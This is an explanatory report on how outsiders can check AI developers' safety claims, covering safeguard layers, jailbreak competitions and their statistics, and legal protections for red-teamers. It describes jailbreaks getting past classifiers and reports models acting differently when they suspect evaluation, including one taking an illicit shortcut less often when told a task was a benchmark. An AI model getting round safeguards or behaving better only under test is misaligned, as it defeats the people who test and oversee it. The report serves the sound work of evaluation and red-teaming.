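# Checking AI developers' public safety claims against what users can get the models to do

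## What developers claim, how safeguards work and why gaps appear

AI developers publish claims about how safe their models are, and anyone with access to a released model can check those claims against what it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Election safeguards update* that its tests showed users who asked about the November 2026 US midterms were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". In October, testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated.

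Both findings can be true, because Anthropic measured how often its models searched the web, not whether their answers were correct. It had run more than 600 prompts (about 200 questions, each in three variations), and Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched 92% and 95% of the time, respectively. A search brings in current pages, but the model can still misread them. Anthropic replied to the nonprofit's result that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test went through the interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

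A safety claim is a developer's public statement about what a model will not do, how well it is protected or how the developer tested it. Eliciting an output or behaviour means getting the model to produce it, through ordinary use or deliberate effort.

### Where the claims appear and who relies on them

Developers make most of their safety claims when they release a new model. The launch post summarizes the claims, and a longer document, the system card or model card, reports the tests behind them. According to the introduction to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), such cards include known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, and Google may update them later. The documents vary greatly in length. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages, while xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports its misuse results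 in one small table.

That table shows how much a qualifier can matter. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under attack. Its figures support this, with a violation rate of 0.00 for plain harmful requests and at most 0.02 with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. But the rate was 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that act as agents, using tools over several steps. Without the words "in chat mode", xAI's own figures would contradict its claim.

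Developers also make claims in policy documents, such as OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Some of these documents are safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections a company intends to apply as its models grow more capable. In *Second Key Update* (2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such a framework. Executives also make claims in posts and interviews. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, attributed the timing to the company's greater confidence in its guardrails, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

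The press repeats such statements. SecurityWeek, for instance, relayed Anthropic's report that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Governments and businesses that build on a model also depend on the claims. The US government took the matter seriously enough to impose export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Ordinary users are the largest group, and very few of them will ever open a system card. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue cited, and about 42% of those users search for information with them.

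### One request through a deployed product

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, and a commercial model has several. If someone pastes a program's code into Fable 5 and asks for its security flaws, the request is ambiguous. The program's owner needs the answer to fix the flaws, but an attacker could use it to break in.

One safeguard, limiting who can use a model, applies before the user types anything. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

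The next safeguard is trained refusal, the model's own tendency to decline requests. Developers produce it mostly by having people rate the model's outputs and training the model on the ratings. They then add adversarial training, in which they write attacks themselves and train the model to resist them. Some also remove harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues describe weaknesses in each of these methods. Human ratings are inconsistent, developers can't be sure they have removed every harmful document from such a large dataset, and it is hard to specify the wanted behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it across all real uses.

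Fable 5 therefore also has classifiers. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Checking outputs lets it stop a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day but resembles an attack, such as developing exploits. Low-risk dual use is more useful for defence than for attack, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the first two categories.

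The request to find flaws can fall on either side of that line. Anthropic counts it as low-risk if other widely available models would find the same flaws, and as high-risk if they would not. Because a classifier cannot draw this line perfectly, the company knowingly blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A user who meets one may think the model is overcautious, even though the developer set the safeguard to block such requests deliberately.

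When a classifier blocks the request, it goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. Axios reports that the same happens with certain requests in biology and chemistry, and with attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs). The theory is that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous tasks, so a mistake by that model would do less harm. Users see a message when the weaker model answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Without that message, someone checking a claim about Fable 5 might mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable 5's.

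The last safeguard is monitoring, in which Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of abuse. To help with this, it keeps business customers' data for 30 days for models at Fable 5's level. Google lists much the same measures for Gemini 4 Argon: training, safeguards that act while the model answers, monitoring with enforcement against accounts, and a separate route for trusted users.

Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. The layers work in different ways, so one may stop a request that gets past another. A prompt that gets the model to answer instead of refusing can still produce an answer that the output classifier recognises and blocks. The model may still refuse a request worded to get past the classifier. If both fail, the user gets an answer, but the developer may detect repeated requests and close the account. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their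 misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same request one time in a thousand. Real layers will do worse, because the same wording can get past two systems trained on similar examples.

A person who gets past a model's trained refusal has found a fault in one layer of safeguards, but not necessarily in the product as a whole. A developer's safety claim about the product can therefore be true even if the same claim about the underlying model would be false. This distinction mostly disappears for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run and modify them on their own machines without the developer's classifiers or monitoring.

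### Ordinary failures, jailbreaks and uplift

Some gaps appear even when users aren't trying to get around safeguards. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked chatbots plain questions about the midterms. It found that 29% of the answers to generic English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter and affect their ability to vote. Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4, a day late. Refusals and misuse classifiers do not address this problem, because the questions were harmless.

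Failures under attack count against different claims than failures in ordinary use. When a developer says its chatbot gives voters current information, it is making a promise about ordinary use. A claim that a model withstands determined misuse is about people who are trying to break it, so a refusal to answer a polite question is very little evidence that the claim is true.

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic also has a milder grade, the minor jailbreak, which in most cases only unblocks behaviour the company had blocked as a safety margin. Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. Developers have an interest in grading their own failures leniently, but the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks is sound, because an attacker who can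 unlock one behaviour can get much less from the model than one who can unlock many.

How much an output matters depends on its uplift, meaning how far it takes a user beyond what other available tools and sources already provide. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same output today would give an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Uplift therefore changes as other tools and sources improve. Nobody can judge it from the output alone, because text that looks alarming may only repeat a textbook, and the step a user was missing may look dull.

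Third-party testers examine a model without being employed or contracted by its developer. They include organizations such as ISD and private individuals with ordinary subscriptions. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, also test models. AISI does red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and it often gets access before release.

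### Why users find what the tests missed

A test covers one version of a model in one configuration, but the public uses the same model in many configurations. According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, some of the filters on Google's hosted models are fixed, but business customers set the thresholds of others and write the standing instructions that guide the model. Two companies can therefore offer nominally the same model with quite different behaviour, and neither setup necessarily matches the one in the developer's card. The dispute over Claude's election answers was partly about such a difference in configuration, and the gap between Grok 4.20's results in chat and as an agent is another example.

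Products also change after launch, sometimes becoming stricter in one area and more permissive in another. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests than its predecessor did. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes moving the boundary in biology so that the classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests. OpenAI announced on October 20, two weeks before the midterms, that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled with state and local election officials. A test from September would have missed that change, and a claim that was true when written can likewise become outdated.

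If a model fails on one request in ten thousand, a test of 600 prompts, the size of Anthropic's election test, has about a 94% chance of finding no failures, but a million such requests a day would produce about a hundred. Repeated attempts also make a failure more likely. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on developers' own figures, found that attackers using prompt injection (inputs built to circumvent a model's safeguards) still succeed about half the time if they have ten tries. If the tries are independent, each succeeds roughly 7% of the time. A developer could accurately say that such a model resists 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who tries ten times gets through about half the time.

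Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks its developers thought of, but other people keep devising new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks by inviting the public to try. Anthropic wrote at Fable 5's launch that it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around its safeguards, and it has since said that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible. Defences have nonetheless improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing several hours is a real obstacle for a casual attacker but a fairly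 small one for a criminal group.

The last cause, which is peculiar to AI, is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

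A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, and if it does, the test can make it look either more or less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acting as agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

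*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying shift, found in a small outside experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting illicit shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly reacted, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. It fits OpenAI's result better than it first appears to, though, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that the task was part of one. If that explains the drop, a safety test loses most of its value when the model can guess what it measures, and an outsider's everyday request may be harder to recognise as a test than a developer's standard tests.

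## Working out what a safety claim says and what would contradict it

Before testing a model, an outsider has to work out what observation would disprove the developer's claim. One bad answer is enough to disprove some claims, but others can't be disproved by anything the model outputs. Anthropic's statements about Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026, include nearly every kind of claim a developer can make.

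### Six kinds of claim

A single counterexample contradicts an absolute claim. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that Fable 5's classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on a set of cyberattack tasks. According to the chart's caption, those tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 halfway through such a task would therefore not contradict the claim, but progress in response to a plain request would. A check of the word "any" could start with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Fable 5 may have made progress in the three unflagged runs, or before the flags in the others, but the result doesn't show whether it did.

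xAI's statement that Grok 4.20 refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode may sound absolute, but "almost" makes it a claim about a rate. One failure can't contradict a rate. That takes many trials, and they have to be trials of whatever the developer measured. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who got through with a different technique, even every time, would not have contradicted that figure.

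Comparative claims are about at least two models, so breaking one of them does little to contradict the claim. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said tests had shown the model's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model", which covers every developer's models. The launch post made narrower claims. Its chart compared Fable 5 with Anthropic's own earlier models, and it said an unnamed outside partner had found Fable 5 the most robust "of any model tested". To contradict the broader claim, someone would have to run the same attacks on another company's model and find that it resisted them better than Fable 5 did.

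The comparison is also limited to safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. In the system card's general test of harmful requests, run through the developer interface, Fable 5 gave harmless answers 96.94% of the time, slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.8 (97.46%) and Sonnet 4.6 (97.71%). Those figures would not support calling it Anthropic's safest model overall.

A test result is a record of what happened on one occasion. The same outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-turn harmful cybersecurity requests (one message and one answer), with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. That result would still be true if a different jailbreak worked later, or if one of the 30 worked over a longer conversation. Only evidence that the test went differently could contradict it, although a new jailbreak may well disprove the conclusion readers drew from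 it.

A process claim is about how a developer built or tested something. For example, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT drew on voting information compiled with election officials. A wrong answer about a polling place would not make that claim false. An outsider can check a process claim only by asking the people involved, which is easier if the developer names them.

Risk judgements are the hardest claims to contradict. Anthropic originally called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low" in the executive summary of Fable 5's system card but "very low" in a later chapter. It corrected the summary on June 25, more than two weeks after launch. Readers could not have worked out which was right by observing the model, because neither term came with a number. A judgement becomes checkable when the developer adds a forecast, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity when it said it expected the classifiers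 to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

### What Anthropic claimed at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic wrote in the launch post for Fable 5 that an external bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, the hours came from a public competition in which people attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5 as most readers will assume. The safeguards had two components. The classifier was the same, but the probe, which screens traffic by reading the model's internal activity, was a version that Anthropic had trained on Opus 4.8.

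By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. That is about one attempt every 36 seconds, which suggests many quick retries. Two jailbreaks succeeded, but each worked on only one task, and both tasks were simpler ones that also have defensive uses. A separate private competition targeted Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

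Participants worked under restrictions that a real attacker might not face. They had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short, mostly simple tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but it also shows that some attacks on easy tasks succeeded before launch. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, also succeeded before launch, exploiting a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards. Adapting its method to the launch version took five days.

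None of this contradicts the claim, which is only about universal jailbreaks. By the system card's definition, a counterexample would need one method that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". The outputs would also have to come from Fable 5, and Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed whether those in one researcher's screenshots did. Finally, the tasks have to be ones the classifiers are meant to block. On launch day, outsiders had only a general description of these tasks. After the July relaunch, Anthropic published a list, which leaves out scams without malware, cheating in games and getting past captchas.

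Anthropic wrote that outside organisations had so far found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", but added an important qualifier, the most important in the claim, that AISI, the UK government's testing institute, "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". According to AISI's account in the system card, its testers had a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they had extended it to agentic work, where it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks, but they thought changes to the attack might achieve this and were still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

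Whether AISI's result contradicts the "several days" forecast depends on what counts as a classifier failing. The classifiers lasted hours if one useful answer to an attacker's question counts, but they lasted the whole of AISI's short test if only a completed long task does. Anthropic can fairly argue for the second definition, since it had weighted the classifiers' training towards long tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. But it didn't say in advance what would count as failure, so a critic can just as fairly choose the first. AISI also warned against using its times to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to the new setting.

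Press reports and Anthropic itself soon dropped the caveat about AISI's progress. ITPro quoted a shorter statement from the company in which outside organisations "also failed to find universal jailbreaks". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeated the 1,000-hour figure. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic listed AISI among the testers and wrote that none had "yet" found a universal jailbreak. Someone who checks a claim as the press reports it may therefore test something the developer didn't quite write, or miss a qualification the developer included.

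Anthropic's other prominent figure was about inconvenience to users. It said the safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This figure covers all sessions, harmful or harmless, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over people who use the model very differently. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might have met the safeguards every day. If 4% of sessions touched on such subjects and every one of them triggered a safeguard, the claim would still be true. The figure is also compatible with the view of Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). Only Anthropic can see all the sessions, so outsiders could at most cast doubt on the number with a large sample of ordinary use from the same weeks.

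Anthropic added that in sessions where Fable 5 did not hand over to Opus 4.8, its performance was "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. For two days, a further safeguard gave reason to doubt this. It was aimed at people using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card as saying that this safeguard reduced the quality of the model's help without switching models or telling the user, so a session with no handover could still give the user weaker help. Anthropic expected this to affect few people, and on June 11 it changed the safeguard to a visible handover like the others. Until then, comparing the two models on that sort of work might have contradicted the claim, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic had access to both.

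### What zero findings and block rates imply

Suppose each attempt to break a model succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no successes. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*. If 300 attempts all fail, it is about 1%. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts could expect about ten successes.

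The formula gives a bound of 0.15% for the 2,000 failed submissions in Fable 5's private competition, and 0.003% for 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The second bound is not as close to proof as it looks, because the attempts were not independent. One person's attempts are mostly variations on the same few ideas, and if the idea is bad, we learn little more from the thousandth variation than from the tenth.

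Hours are an even worse unit, because what testers find in an hour depends on their skill. AISI's red-teamers found universal jailbreaks within hours, and less skilled people could easily find less in a thousand. The bound also describes the average attempt by the people who took part, whereas a developer needs to worry about the best attacker.

The number of tries matters for block rates, as it does for prompt injection. If a safeguard blocks 99% of independent tries, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 tries it is about 95%. Independence is again a strong assumption, and the formula can overstate or understate the risk. A classifier that blocks a given text once may block it every time, in which case repeating the text doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker who learns from each block will do better than the formula predicts.

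An outsider can use the same arithmetic to work out how many failures would contradict such a claim. If the true failure rate is 1%, we should expect about one failure in 100 trials, and two or three would not be surprising. Four or more would happen only about 2% of the time, so four would be fairly strong evidence against the 99% figure, provided the trials used the technique that Anthropic had measured. The model's answers would also need to be detailed enough to help an attacker, because Anthropic wrote that in the small remainder of cases the model might give information, but not in that much detail.

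### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge

Anthropic had put an earlier claim of this sort to a public test. On February 3, 2025, it announced Constitutional Classifiers, the approach on which it later modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the private test behind this claim. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited actively took part over two months. It offered them up to $15,000 to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions.

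The total of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious, since Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate on participants' reports of their own hours, and acknowledge that it may be too high.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error and didn't count it. The error let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Leaving the report out is reasonable if the safety claim is about the classifier, but it contradicts a claim about the product, because the user still received the text.

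The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic had since built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but it had tested that version on machine-generated attacks and not with the human red-teamers. The new version blocked over 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The announcement therefore covered two different systems, and the one that people had failed to break was the impractical prototype. VentureBeat's headline described the newer version's result as a method that "blocks 95% of jailbreaks", as if the machine-generated attacks were a fair sample of everything people might try.

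Anthropic opened the public challenge on the day of the announcement. For a week, anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

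According to results Anthropic added to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline because that participant had to feed in parts of the final answer. The other two got answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

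The public needed about as many hours to find a universal jailbreak as the invited participants had spent without finding one. The public's success is less surprising if we count people instead of hours or attempts. Zero successes among 183 invited participants gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on each person's chance of success. The public rate, one in 339 or about 0.3%, is well below that. At that rate, a group of 183 would find no universal jailbreak about 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions, the rules and the length of the test all differed, but it suggests that the private result gave little reason to expect the public to fail.

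In its update, Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed what it found. Both points are fair, although a real attacker would also have more than a week. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 and concluded that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks, especially if combined with other methods". This was a weaker claim than the one it had made ten days earlier, that they "filter the overwhelming majority of jailbreaks".

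The challenge did not contradict the original claim, since nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the private test and Anthropic had warned from the start that the classifiers might not stop every one. But it did refute the stronger conclusion a casual reader would have drawn, that the classifiers would stop every universal jailbreak.

The programmer Simon Willison raised a different objection while the challenge was still running. He wrote that he was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The private test had revealed some of these gaps. Nine reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, and over 30 got an answer to the easiest one.

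Sharma and colleagues defend their choice with a simple model in which making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The argument holds for a novice who needs help with every step, but not for someone with training who is stuck on just one, for whom the narrow jailbreaks matter most.

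### The case for publishing the figures

By January 2026 Anthropic had a newer set of classifiers and similarly claimed that testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, called the result impressive but noted that testers had still found narrower jailbreaks. People easily misread such numbers, which may be a reason for developers not to publish them.

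Developers should publish figures like these, mainly because they let other people find the problems. Nearly everything that weakens the 1,000-hour claim, from the substitute model to AISI's progress, comes from Anthropic's own documents. If Anthropic had written only that Fable 5 was "safe for general use", as it did in the first sentence of the launch post, outsiders would have had almost nothing to check. Published details also make it possible to compare what developers disclose. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is and compares it with cards from OpenAI and Google. Naming the testers also helps, because sceptics then know whom to ask. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) do this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, their paper on the newer classifiers, where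 they thank AISI, its US counterpart and the nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system.

Customers can use the numbers too. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reported AISI's finding that protection varies from company to company, and a buyer can't see such differences in general assurances. Results from different tests are a poor basis for comparing companies, but a series from one test can be quite informative. The fall from 73% to 57% to 5% across Anthropic's last three models, under the same automated attacker, is probably more informative to a buyer than the 1,000 hours.

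A number without its context can make people more confident than they should be, and the press coverage of Fable 5 suggests that this happens quickly. Putting the essential context in the same sentence, where a journalist is likely to copy it, would help more than leaving the number out. For the bug bounty, Anthropic could have added in only about a dozen words that the target was mostly Opus 4.8 and that two narrow jailbreaks had worked.

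## Legal risks for outside testers and the protections on offer

Anyone can check a claim about election answers by asking plain questions, but testing whether a model resists misuse requires trying to misuse it, which developers generally forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks, and that the companies' documents did not make clear when research would be an exception. These terms are meant to deter attackers, but they apply equally to people who want to report the problems they find.

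### What a tester risks

The most likely penalty is losing the account. A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. Breaking it also breaks the terms of service, which let the developer close the account or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. One of them, the artist Reid Southen, had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarises existing work. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Testers who use the same model for other projects may have to stop those too.

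A developer could also sue a tester under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. A jailbreak doesn't fit this description well, because the tester logs in with a valid account and types into the box the company provides. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. That should help testers, but the case was about a police officer who looked up a licence plate, and Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis of attacks on AI models complex.

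Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is the other US law that worries testers. It prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues describe arose in conventional security research. Their AI examples are mainly suspended accounts, but one is from a court case. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by arguing that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

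Criminal law is a smaller risk for most tests, but it rules out a few entirely. Many CFAA violations can be crimes, as can wilful violations of section 1201 for commercial gain. Some outputs are also illegal in themselves. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, even for red-teaming, and that the danger is greatest with image and video generators. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. A tester may commit a serious offence by getting a model to produce one or by keeping it as evidence, and no developer can authorise either act.

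### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". They must try to avoid harming anyone, and they must use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

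The phrase "security flaw" is a problem for AI testers because it's unclear which faults it covers. A chatbot that reveals other customers' conversations clearly has a security flaw, but racist hiring advice, though a serious fault, is probably not one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, existing protections may not cover tests for inaccuracy, discrimination, toxicity or synthetic intimate images. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers is somewhere in between, because a safeguard has failed in a way that matters to security, but the tester hasn't broken into anything or seen anyone else's data. There is a good argument that the policy covers such a jailbreak, but few testers would want to be the first to rely on that argument with a prosecutor.

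The policy also states only how federal prosecutors intend to act. It doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department can change it without Congress. In 2024 the department said it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations, pressed the department for guidance on AI. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported in January 2026 that the department had not issued any. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told the site that the policy had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

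British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if no damage follows. As passed, the act had no defence for good-faith research, so testers depend on the system owner's permission. Some owners give it in advance. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists the UK Ministry of Defence as one of them, though for conventional security research.

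### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, may grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security research already has one. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics asked for a wider one covering "trustworthiness" research on harmful or undesirable outputs generally. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the idea.

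The office refused, but for reasons that mostly help testers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three things researchers said they had to get around, and finds that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to any of them:

- **Account requirements.** A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if the person had no permission to use them. Breaking into the login system would be different.
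- **Rate limits.** These restrict how fast someone can send requests. A lock in the sense of section 1201 requires a person to supply something, such as a password, to get in. A rate limit only requires people to hold back.
- **Safeguards on outputs.** A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through the filters in normal use, so the filters don't control access to a copyrighted work. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

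The office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption could not remove. It cited a statement in Longpre and colleagues' own paper that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions, which they had written to argue for a second kind of protection.

The office's reasoning in the decision may persuade a judge, but it is not a court ruling, and it rests on what the office called a thin record. A footnote about new accounts adds, "This is not an approval of this conduct." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that a researcher threatened under section 1201 for using one of these techniques may now have grounds to dismiss the threat. It adds that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the decision does not affect the CFAA. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking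 Carveout* reports that the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, another official there, said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

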